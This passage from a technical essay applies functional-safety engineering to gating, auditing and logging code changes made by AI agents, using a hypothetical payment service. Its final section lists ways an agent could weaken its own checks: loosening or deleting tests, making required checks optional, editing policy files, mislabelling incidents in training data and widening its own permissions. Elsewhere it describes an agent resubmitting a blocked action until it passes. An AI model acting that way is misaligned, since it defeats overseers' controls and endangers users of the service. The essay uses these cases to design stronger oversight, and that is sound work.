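| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor | No learned component | Only someone who broke the secure hardware |

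The audit is graded on three scales, and its overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that an adversary who wants an undeserved good result can attack whichever side is weakest. If a developer won't disclose which model it uses, the audit can score at most 1 on the second scale. A named person must sign the opinion, even if AI systems gathered the evidence.

Suppose the payment company's own audit team checks the agent with a model from the same family and relies on the provider's logs. These three choices get grades of 1, 0 and 1, and the lowest sets the audit's overall grade at 0. Using another developer's model and tools would raise the overall grade to 1. To reach grade 2, which the researchers suggest for high-risk systems, the company would also need an outside auditor and logs that an external witness can verify. Grade 2 is stricter about who does the audit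 than IEC 61508, under which a separately managed unit of the same company can count as an independent organisation.

The researchers calculated that an internal audit like this one would find and report 3% of the faults the agent had missed, averaged over four types of fault, compared with 84% for an outside audit with a different model, fixed checks and secure records. They assumed the inputs rather than measuring them, including a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds, so the percentages only illustrate their audit model. They also acknowledge that equal grades from an auditor on different scales, such as a 2 for control and a 2 for evidence, may not mean equal protection.

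Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. The levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information and a broader look at the company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all these companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

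An AAL describes the audit rather than the safeguards, so it is not a kind of SIL despite the similar name. An AAL-2 audit could show with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor. The proposed audits would include AI that developers use internally, so auditors could examine how a developer's own agents change its code. If the payment company rents its agent from an audited developer, the audit may help it judge the supplier, but the company still needs someone independent to assess its own levels, floors and threshold.

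## What must be recorded for an audit

Suppose the payment company's agent changes a setting so that the service waits 3 seconds for the bank instead of 30. The edit lands without a human reviewer. Three weeks later, the bank slows down for an afternoon, most payments fail, and the company loses $2 million. An auditor would want to know:

- Why did this change land without a person reading it?
- Would the same change get the same tier today?
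- Who set the threshold, and on what evidence?
- Which hazard does each floor protect against, and why did none apply here?

By the time of an audit, the company may have retrained the risk-scoring model, replaced the agent and edited the rules. It can answer the auditor's questions only if it stored the necessary information when the change was merged.

### The chain from hazard to test result

Lundteigen treats documentation, competence and procedures as a foundation for all other work in functional safety. Engineers document their assumptions, requirements, installation, analyses and tests. If each document refers to the one before it, an auditor can follow the links from a hazard to a test result or back, which engineers call traceability.

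For the machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, the chain might look like this:

1. The hazard analysis lists the injury an operator could suffer by lifting the cover while the blade turns.
2. The safety requirements specification sets the response: when the cover rises by 5 mm, the blade must stop within one second, at SIL 2.
3. The design documents identify the switch, circuit, motor and brake that carry out this function.
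4. The test report gives the measured stopping time, for example 0.8 seconds.

An auditor can learn why the switch exists by tracing it back to the injury. If the measured time were 1.2 seconds, the auditor could also see which hazard the machine no longer controls.

The payment company can build the same chain for the parts of its scheme that people decide. It can trace a floor on refund code back to the hazard of paying money out instead of collecting it, and forward to a test in which someone submits a refund edit and confirms that the gate requires reviewers. It can trace the threshold back to the owner's limit of one outage in ten years, and forward to a test on known harmful changes.

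The company can't fully justify an individual change. It can show that the timeout edit landed because its score of 0.006 was below the threshold of 0.02. But the score came from the model's weights, and no written argument explains it.

The gap is smaller for simple scores. If the score comes from a logistic regression, the company can store the facts about the change and the weight of each fact, and an auditor can redo the sum by hand. GitLab's design uses a fixed function that takes a language model's answers as input. An auditor could check the function, but not why the model gave those answers.

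### Explanation, replay and statistics

A company can offer three kinds of evidence in place of the missing argument.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation written by a model | Which facts a reviewer should check | That those facts produced the score |
| Exact replay of the decision | That the recorded model and input give the recorded score | That the score was right, or why the model gave it |
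| Statistics on many changes | How often the gate misses harmful changes | Why it missed this one |

**Explanation.** GitLab's design gives a plain-language reason for every risk level. In its example, a change is high-risk because it modifies a file that handles login sessions and affects four programs that depend on it. An auditor can check both facts against the code, but a language model can give a plausible reason that didn't influence its answer. One test is to run the model again on a version of the change that affects no other programs. If the risk level stays the same, the four dependent programs probably mattered less than the explanation suggested.

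An explanation can also be true but leave out the danger. For the timeout edit, a model might write that the change alters one setting and no program logic.

AWS stores the agent's reasoning for each action, along with the tool it chose, the policy that applied, the result and the effect on its trust score. Operators can ask about any decision in plain English. Although reasoning stored before an action is still the agent's own account, it is better evidence than an explanation generated after an outage, because the agent couldn't have adapted it to the outcome.

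Rerunning the approved model on the same change can reveal that someone altered the stored score or that the gate used a different model. It can't show that the score was right, because the model would reproduce a wrong score too. If the timeout edit gets 0.006 again, the auditor learns that the gate worked as designed and that the design has a weakness.

A large enough test can show that the score and the reviewers meet their target of 1 in 73, but they would still miss some harmful changes. The timeout edit could be one of these, and a single miss doesn't contradict the test result. But the owner of a failed service usually wants to know about one specific change, which an average can't explain.

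The payment company needs statistics to justify the threshold, replay to confirm that it applied the threshold, and an explanation to help people find the fault.

### Why the same model may give a different answer

Exact replay is difficult. Developers can make a language model always choose the most likely word, but small differences may remain because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of additions can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order of additions inside a model can depend on the type of processor and on how many other requests the computer is handling.

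Small differences in a numerical score between runs matter only near the threshold. If a rerun gave the timeout edit 0.0061 instead of 0.006, the edit would still land, but a change that first scored 0.01999 might not land if a rerun raised its score by the same amount.

When a model writes a review, a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words it picks, and the rest of the review may then differ. RADAR's AI reviewer needs a confidence of 8 out of 10 to approve a change, and it might give the same change an 8 in one run and a 7 in the next.

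The company can reduce the variation by keeping the same model weights, software libraries and type of processor, and by processing one change at a time. This is slower, and it is impossible if the company rents the model from a supplier that has withdrawn the old version. A more practical approach is to store the original output and rerun the review many times. If the model approves the change in 97 of 100 runs, the original approval was typical, but if it approves in only 55, the change was approved partly by luck. AWS handles a similar problem in testing by checking which tools an agent calls, and in what order, instead of comparing its wording.

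RADAR could treat the same change differently today even if its model were perfectly repeatable, because its decision also depends on facts outside the change, such as that day's percentile cut-off, the source's recent record and the organisation's settings. If a source has a daily cap of 2,000, RADAR won't automatically land its 2,001st change that day, even if that change is identical to the first. Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR excludes runbooks with certain keywords in their names, such as "test", so renaming a runbook could affect what happens to the same edit. An auditor needs these values as they stood when the change landed, because they may be different now.

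There may also be little evidence for a threshold, as was the case when Meta relaxed one of RADAR's thresholds. An auditor would want to know who approved the threshold change, what data they saw and what miss rate they expected.

### The five dimensions of *Auditable Agents*

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a record must contain before anyone can judge an agent's conduct. The paper distinguishes accountability from auditability. Accountability means that an auditor can determine whether the agent followed the rules and who was responsible. Auditability is the property of a system that makes this possible, and auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened.

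They write the result of an audit as a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is the circumstances, ν is whether the action complied with a stated policy, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is how well the record is protected against alteration. Each part requires its own dimension of auditability.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Example in the payment service |
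|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The exact edit, as well as the fact that the agent made one |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Failed attempts, retries and approvals before the change landed |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | The names of both reviewers, where a rule requires two |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The person who gave the agent the task, and any other agent that did part of it |
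| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Protection against later edits to the log |

A log can have high coverage but low fidelity. If it lists 95 of an agent's 100 actions but records only 6 of the 10 details an auditor needs about each, its coverage is 95% and its fidelity is 60%.

Missing context can also hide misconduct. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets approval on the second attempt. Without the failed attempt, the log would show an ordinary approved email. Similarly, a code change that passed risk scoring on its fifth version could look the same as one that passed on its first.

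Nian and colleagues allow three answers to a policy check: the action complied, it violated the policy, or the record is not enough to decide. They prove that the answer is always "not enough to decide" if the policy depends on a field that none of the relevant records contain. Suppose two different people must approve every billing change, but the log stores only the number of approvals, not who gave them. If billing changes are 5% of the agent's work, or 36,500 a year, nobody could check whether any of them followed the rule, however much else the log contained.

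This result applies to rules that a program can check, such as one requiring approval before an action. It doesn't cover a rule like "a change must not make payments less reliable", which requires judgement.

#### The evidence

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of results.

A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from a language model. Researchers who cite the scan infer that systems with such basic flaws are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan didn't measure the records.

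During use, a program called Aegis intercepts each of the agent's tool calls before it runs, checks it against policies and writes a signed record. In a test, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. If the payment agent made 100 tool calls for a change, Aegis would add less than a second to that change, so the delay is a weak reason for keeping poor records. Its protection is less certain, because by the 3/n rule, blocking all 48 attacks is compatible with missing 1 in 16. Aegis also records which agent acted, but not always the full chain of people and agents behind the action.

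If logs are lost, a tracing method may still show which agent wrote which part of a text. It hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, which someone with the key can detect. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test, with all agent identifiers removed, it scored 21% to 25%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. If this score is the share of correct attributions, random guessing among four to six agents would do about as well. But the other methods scored far lower than that, which suggests the measure is stricter. The method can't recover a missing approval or threshold.

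Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they built all three tools themselves and haven't done a complete audit of a real system. They also don't say what score on each dimension is good enough. The framework is most useful for finding missing fields before a company needs them.

### A sample record for one change

The record below applies the framework to the timeout edit. For each field, the right-hand column gives the question that nobody could answer without it.

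| Field | Entry | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | A digital fingerprint of the edit and of the code it applied to | Is the edit that passed the gates the one that landed? |
| Request | "Reduce delays at checkout", from an engineer on the payments team | Who asked for this work? |
| Agent | Agent version 3.2, with the exact version of its language model | Which other changes came from the same agent and model? |
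| Risk model | Version 7, with its software and settings; it read the whole edit | Which model should the auditor rerun, and did it see everything? |
| Score | 0.006 | How far was the change from needing a reviewer? |
| Threshold | 0.02, version 4; the head of payments approved it on 10 January, citing test report 31 | Who set the threshold, and on what evidence? |
| Policy and floor | Rules version 14; no floor matched | Did the rules require a reviewer, and to protect against which hazard? |
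| Gate results | Tests: passed, test suite version 212. Score: below the threshold. Staged rollout: no alarm in 30 minutes | Which gates missed the fault? |
| Earlier attempts | None | Did the agent resubmit the change until it passed? |
| Override and reason | None | Did a person overrule a gate, and why? |
| Landing | 4 March, 14:12, automatic | Which code was running when the outage began? |
| Later outcome | Added 25 March: outage when the bank slowed down; two engineers traced it to this change | Should the next test count this change as a miss? |
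| Previous record's hash | The fingerprint of the record before this one | Has anyone altered or removed an earlier record? |

With this record, the auditor can answer the four opening questions. The change landed because it scored below the threshold and no floor applied. Rerunning the change through the current model and rules would show whether it would get the same tier today. The threshold entry leads to a named person and a test report. The rules file should link each floor to a hazardous event, and the auditor would find that no floor protected against losing payments because of a shorter wait for the bank.

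The gates therefore followed the company's rules, but the rules set no floor for this case. Without a record of the policy version, the auditor couldn't distinguish this from a case in which a floor existed but the gate failed to apply it. The company would fix the first problem by adding a floor and the second by repairing the gate.

Version numbers are useful only if the company keeps what they refer to. It has to store each old set of rules, each threshold decision and, for replay, each risk model. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. By comparison, a year of records for the agent's 730,000 changes would need about 15 gigabytes, at 20 kilobytes per record.

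Each override needs a written reason, as GitLab plans to require. The record should also state which version of the change each gate assessed. Otherwise, it could show a low risk score for code that the model never assessed.

When a person reviews a change, the company should also record what that person saw. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs and model versions isn't enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. For a code review, it would also help to record whether the reviewer saw the score before deciding and how long they had the change open, since a two-second approval of a 50-file change is weak evidence of a review.

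### Protecting the log from later changes

After an expensive outage, the people responsible have a reason to improve the record. Nian and colleagues grade the protection against this from 0 to 3:

- **Level 0:** anyone with access can alter an entry without leaving a trace.
- **Level 1:** the system accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones.
- **Level 2:** each entry contains the hash of the previous one.
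- **Level 3:** the system also signs entries digitally, so outsiders can check them.

A hash is a short value that a program calculates from a file, and even a tiny edit to the file changes it. If someone changed the timeout edit's score from 0.006 to 0.03, the hash of its record would no longer match the one stored in the next record.

Someone who controls the whole log could alter a record and recalculate every later hash, and someone who also holds the signing key could sign the new version. To guard against this, the company can send a daily fingerprint of the log to an outsider, the kind of outside witness that Ghanem and Al-Bander require for grade 2 evidence. The company hashes the day's 2,000 records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, which is the fingerprint. The hashes form a Merkle tree. The company can later prove that a record was in the log by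 supplying 11 other hashes, without revealing the other 1,999 records.

The later outcome goes into a new entry that refers to the original, because changing the original would break the chain. The company should keep the code outside the chained log and store only its hash in the log. If the code turns out to contain a password or a customer's details, staff can then delete it without damaging the log, although they can no longer replay that decision.

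None of this protection makes a record complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a monitoring service that made 4,734 observations of public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it may have read only part of the page, and for 74 of them it had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The hash of a partial page is correct, and someone could sign and witness it, but it doesn't cover the rest of the page.

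The same problem can affect a risk score. Language models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around a model may cut off a long change. A perfectly protected record would then show a low score for the change even though the model never received its last 20 files. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that each important record state whether the observation was complete, which set of cases it came from, and what the observer left out and why.

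### What the law requires

The EU AI Act sets specific logging requirements for high-risk AI systems, and the EU Machinery Regulation does so for machines. These requirements might seem to apply to agents' code changes.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists specific fields only for certain biometric identification systems. Developers of other high-risk systems must work out which events are relevant.

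activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

These duties aren't yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI in a product can be high-risk if it meets that definition. AI used only for automation, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety doesn't count as a safety component, unless its failure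 would endanger health and safety.

The Machinery Regulation has become the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission must add requirements that reflect the AI Act's, including those on logging, and they are to apply by 2 August 2028.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions. It requires manufacturers to design machines that identify the software they need to operate safely and collect evidence of any modification to it. Festo, an automation equipment maker, says the source code or programming logic of safety software must remain available to authorities for at least ten years.

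| Who must act | What they must record or keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Provider or deployer of a high-risk AI system | Automatic logs under their control | At least 6 months |
| Machine manufacturer | Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on sale or into service | 5 years after the upload |
| Manufacturer of a machine whose behaviour evolves by itself | Data on the decisions of its safety software | 1 year after collection |
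| Machine manufacturer | Source code or logic of safety software | At least 10 years |

If an agent edits the program in a factory press's safety controller and the manufacturer uploads the result to machines already in use, the log must show the new version. But these rules don't explicitly require the manufacturer to record the risk score that let the edit skip review. The one-year rule probably doesn't cover that score either, because it concerns decisions by the machine's own safety software.

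Six months would also be too short for the payment company. If the service met its target of one outage in ten years, there would be a 95% chance that the last six months of records contained no outage. To check the target against actual outages, the company would have to keep its records for many years.

Most code changes by agents fall under neither law. An agent that edits an online shop, a social network or an office tool isn't normally a high-risk AI system, and the software it edits isn't part of a machine. The same is true of the payment company's agent and risk score, but the company may still have duties under other laws. If it is a licensed payment institution in the EU, for example, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires it to record, test, assess and approve changes to its computer systems, whether a person or an agent wrote them.

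## Keeping the levels valid when the code, the model or the agent changes

A functional safety assessment covers the service, the agent and the gates as they were when assessed. The payment company's code changes 2,000 times a day, its engineers occasionally retrain the score, and the agent's supplier releases new models. Any of these changes can invalidate the figures the levels are based on, such as the 730 harmful changes a year or a gate's miss rate.

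### How IEC 61508 treats a modification

A modification starts with a written request. Engineers then carry out an impact analysis to determine how changing one part would affect other parts and other systems. Lundteigen describes the main aim of this analysis as finding any reason not to make the change. If the change could affect safety, engineers return to the earliest lifecycle phase it touches and work forward, repeating the verification.

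*So What's an Impact Analysis?*, from the certification company exida, lists typical questions, such as whether the problem is safety-critical and which modules and releases the change affects. For a simple change, the answers can go into the ordinary change-tracking notes. ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* adds that a second competent and independent person should approve the analysis.

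The standard doesn't explain how to carry out the analysis. In *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*, Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues suggest starting with the traceability records, which link the changed item to the code, tests and earlier hazard analyses that depend on it. The team then assesses the risks of making the change and of not making it, and plans the tests. The researchers report that poor analyses have delayed some products by months or years.

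An analyst reviewing the edit that cut the payment service's wait for the bank from 30 seconds to 3 would have traced the setting to the bank connection, and from there to the hazardous event "the service can't charge anyone". The analyst would then have asked how often the bank takes longer than 3 seconds.

### Checking a level against operating data

The standard also requires follow-up when nobody has modified anything, because the original failure rates may have been wrong. Lundteigen explains that staff classify the recorded failures and pick out the dangerous ones that stayed hidden until a test or a real emergency. They use these to recalculate the failure rate at regular intervals. For a single device, the usual approximation is:

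probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The division by 2 reflects the fact that a hidden failure lasts, on average, half an interval before the next test reveals it.

Suppose 100 valves in SIL 2 functions have 15 such failures in five years, a rate of 0.03 per valve per year. With yearly tests, the probability of failure is 0.015, which is outside the SIL 2 band. Testing every six months reduces it to 0.0075. With only 5 failures, yearly tests would give 0.005, and the owner could save money by testing less often. Lundteigen notes that frequent testing compensates for an unreliable valve but doesn't make it more reliable.

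The payment company can't improve a learned score by testing it more often. Frequent tests help with a valve because it works until it sticks, and a repair makes it work again. A score that misjudges a certain kind of change has done so since its release, so more tests would only measure the same miss rate again. If that rate is too high, the company has to lower the threshold, retrain the model, add another gate or land fewer changes.

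### Two thousand modifications a day

Engineers normally analyse a modification against a baseline. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, defines a baseline as a stable version that people can review and develop further. No version of the payment service stays current for even a minute.

If each impact analysis took ten minutes, 2,000 changes a day would require about 42 people working full time, and an independent approver for each analysis would double that. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR has reached 25,000 reviewed changes a day. Meta would need about 520 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each.

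Myklebust and colleagues proposed a solution for human teams, called SafeScrum, before agents created this problem. It divides the work into sprints of one to four weeks. The team first analyses the whole modification, then checks each item for effects on safety when selecting it for a sprint, and logs the result. This makes the analysis part of ordinary planning, but someone still has to think about each item.

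Most of the agent's edits change the payment service, and far fewer would change the gates that protect it, so the company can keep the full procedure for changes to the gates and approve changes to the service by class. Meta already uses class approval for deterministic scripts, which engineers approve once. An agent's edits vary, so approving a class of them means approving limits and tests in advance.

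### The FDA's plans for changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, which could mean an application each time a learned model in the device is retrained. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

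FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that plans covering AI have three parts. The middle column follows the December 2024 version, and the right-hand column applies it to retraining the payment company's score.

| Part of the plan | What it should contain | Possible entry for the risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific, testable changes, how often they will happen, and whether software or people will make them | Engineers retrain the score every three months on newly traced outages; its inputs and purpose stay the same |
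| Modification protocol | Methods for collecting data, retraining, testing against criteria set in advance, and releasing the update | Engineers test on harmful changes kept out of training and release the score only if it meets the required miss rate |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together | The score may learn new faults but get worse at detecting rare old ones |

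The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If the payment company compared each retrained score only with its predecessor and allowed the miss rate to rise by half a percentage point each time, eight retrainings could raise it by 4 points with every version passing its test. That increase is about three times the total miss rate allowed for the score and the reviewers together.

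If a new version fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the old version in place. It may repeat the test only if the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. Without this limit, a bad version with a 5% chance of passing each attempt by luck would have a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

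#### What falls outside a plan

The FDA's hypothetical examples show how narrow a plan should be. In one, a device sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. A retrained model is within the plan if it reduces false alarms and still detects nearly as many emergencies as the original. If the manufacturer finds that the new model can also predict instability, it needs a new authorisation to advertise that ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

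Another device analyses photographs of skin lesions. Its plan covers additional smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but not heat-sensing cameras or a version for patients to use without a doctor. In a third example, the plan lists the retraining of software that recommends ventilator settings, but the retraining falls outside the plan because the manufacturer has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

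Changing the plan itself generally requires a new authorisation too. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell. A software company that approves its own plans faces no such penalty, so an independent assessor should approve those plans and be able to suspend them.

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, and that 72% of the plans reported all the elements the researchers looked for. The study didn't measure whether devices with plans were safer. The plans are a good model for what to write down, but there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

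#### A plan for a class of code changes

The FDA's plans cover changes to a model, while the payment company also needs to approve changes that its agent makes. Its own plan could begin by allowing edits that only delete functions that nothing calls, in at most ten files and outside the billing and login folders. A conventional program would check these conditions. The plan would exclude functions that other programs look up by name while running, because a search of the code may not reveal those calls.

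The company would then review the class instead of each deletion. If the agent made 200 deletions a day, engineers could read a random sample of 20 each day in a little over three hours. If they found no change that broke the class's conditions in 15 days, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 did. This sample would test whether the changes belong to the class. To judge if the class is safe enough, the company would need its record of outages, which takes much longer to build up.

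A class such as "small improvements to checkout" would be useless for this purpose, because no program could check whether an edit belongs to it and no test would cover everything such an edit might do. Approval of a class should also expire, for example after 90 days, so that someone must review it again even if nothing has gone wrong.

### What should trigger a new review

Some events should reopen the review before an approval expires.

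| Trigger | What to retest | How a missed trigger would show |
|---|---|---|
| The company retrains the score | The miss rate at the current threshold, compared with the first approved version and the latest one | The share of low-scoring changes jumps on one day, or the score's version has no test report |
| The agent gets a new model | The harmful share of its changes before any gate, and each gate's miss rate on those changes | Tests or reviewers stop many more serious faults, or suddenly far fewer |
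| Someone moves the threshold | The miss rate at the new threshold, and the reviewers' workload | Reviewers receive fewer changes although the agent proposes as many as before |
| The agent starts making a new kind of change | The list of hazardous events, the floors, and the score's results on that kind of change | More changes match no rule, or a new programming language appears in the records |
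| An incident occurs | The hazard analysis, every gate that missed the change, and similar changes that have already landed | The same fault returns, or the outage is missing from the next test set |

People forget to report such events, so the company should detect as many as possible automatically. Each landing record already contains the versions of the agent, the score, the threshold and the rules. A program could compare these with the versions in the latest assessment and, if any differ, send every code change to a reviewer. For example, this would have forced a review when Meta relaxed RADAR's threshold.

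Version numbers don't show when a supplier has updated a rented model without renaming it. The company could detect such updates by scoring the same 200 old changes every day and looking for differences too large to come from rounding. Version numbers also don't show when the agent starts making new kinds of change, so the company could compare each month's mix of languages, folders and tasks with the mix in the last test.

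The review for a new agent model has to come before the switch. Carlucci and colleagues derive a rule that safeguards must match or exceed the deployed model's capabilities at all times. A record such as RADAR's 60-day history is misleading here, because it would still include the old model's changes for two months after a switch unless someone reset it.

### A new agent model doubles the harmful share

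Suppose the payment company replaces its agent's model, and the new one writes 2 harmful changes in every 1,000 instead of 1. Each gate misses the same share of harmful changes as before. The last column shows what happens if the company also halves the number of changes.

| | Old model, 2,000 changes a day | New model, 2,000 changes a day | New model, 1,000 changes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes a year | 730 | 1,460 | 730 |
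| Left after tests and staged rollout | 7.3 | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| Outages a year if the score and reviewers miss 1 in 73 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Factor they must provide to meet the target | 73 | 146 | 73 |

At full volume, the service would average one outage every five years instead of every ten. To restore the target, the score and the reviewers could miss only 1 in 146 harmful changes, which would move their function from the SIL 1 band to SIL 2. An independent department would then have to assess the function, rather than one independent person. The company would also need to see about 440 harmful changes caught without a miss, up from 220.

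Outages would reveal the problem far too late, because even with the new model there would be an 82% chance of no outage in the first year, compared with 90% before. Counting the harmful changes that the gates stop would reveal it sooner. The automated tests stopped about 25 of these in two weeks with the old model and would stop about 50 with the new one. An alarm set at 38 would have about a 1% chance of going off falsely in any two weeks and a 97% chance of detecting the doubling. To get this count, engineers would have to judge which failed changes could have caused a serious outage, since most test failures are trivial.

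Counting only the harmful changes that the tests stop could be misleading. If the new model made twice as many harmful changes, but with subtler faults, the tests might stop 45% of them instead of 90%. They would still stop about 25 in two weeks, while 11 times as many got past them. The increase would appear at the next gate, where the score and the reviewers would stop about 30 in two weeks instead of about 3 if they caught nearly all of these changes. The company therefore needs a separate count for each gate.

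A cautious company would first give the new model a tenth of the work. Gathering the same evidence would then take 20 weeks instead of two. But if faults take three weeks to appear, only 4,200 of the new model's changes would have landed by then, compared with 42,000 after a full switch. The old model should stay available throughout so that engineers can switch back.

### An agent that can edit its own gates

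In a chemical plant, the ordinary control system keeps the pressure normal, and a separate safety function shuts the plant down if control fails. If control fails once in 10 years and the safety function independently fails on 1 in 200 demands, an accident would happen about once in 2,000 years. But if one in ten control failures came from a stuck sensor that both systems used, that fault would raise the pressure and also keep the safety function from detecting it. An accident would then happen about once in 100 years. Engineers keep protection separate from control mainly to avoid such shared faults.

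Separation is harder when both functions run on the same computer. The IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 has an annex on techniques for independence in space and time, which means that one program can't overwrite another's memory or use up the processor time the other needs.

An agent that can edit its own gates creates a similar link between the source of the danger and the protection against it. Even without hostile intent, an agent told to get a failing change through might loosen the test that stopped it. If one edit disabled the payment service's automated tests and nobody noticed, outages would rise from one in ten years to about one a year.

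| Part of the gates | How an agent could weaken it | How to keep it separate |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | It deletes a check or loosens the expected result | Keep a protected set of tests where the agent can't write |
| Pipeline settings, which decide what runs before landing | It makes a required test optional | Use the approved settings, never the version inside the proposed change |
| Policy files | It removes a folder from a floor | Require approval from two named owners |
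| The score's training data | It writes an incident report that blames the wrong change | Have people assign the cause, and block the agent's access to labels and test cases |
| Permissions | It gives its own account wider access | Give administrators separate accounts that the agent can't use |

The code-hosting service should enforce these restrictions, because an agent can ignore or misread an instruction. The 61508 Association (2023) similarly expects a configuration management system to prevent unauthorised modifications. That system should cover the source code, test plans, test results and every tool used to create or test the software.

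Meta excludes runbooks with "test" in their names from RADAR, which keeps some human oversight of automated changes to its test infrastructure. But a runbook's name is weak evidence of what it edits, and one called "repair flaky checks" might get past the filter. RADAR's AI reviewer also counts updates to existing tests as a sign of safety. Adding a test is usually harmless, but a gate should treat loosening one as a risk.

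Gates can weaken gradually even when each single edit is restricted. Carlucci and colleagues point out that code review examines individual changes and not their cumulative effect on security. The payment company should therefore name an owner for each gate and regularly compare all the gates with the versions the assessors approved.

When a new feature requires a different test result, a person should first change the protected test as a separate modification with its own impact analysis, and the agent's code can follow. If this affected 1% of the agent's work, it would mean 20 modifications a day. If an analyst and an independent approver each spent ten minutes on every modification, they would need less than seven hours a day in total.
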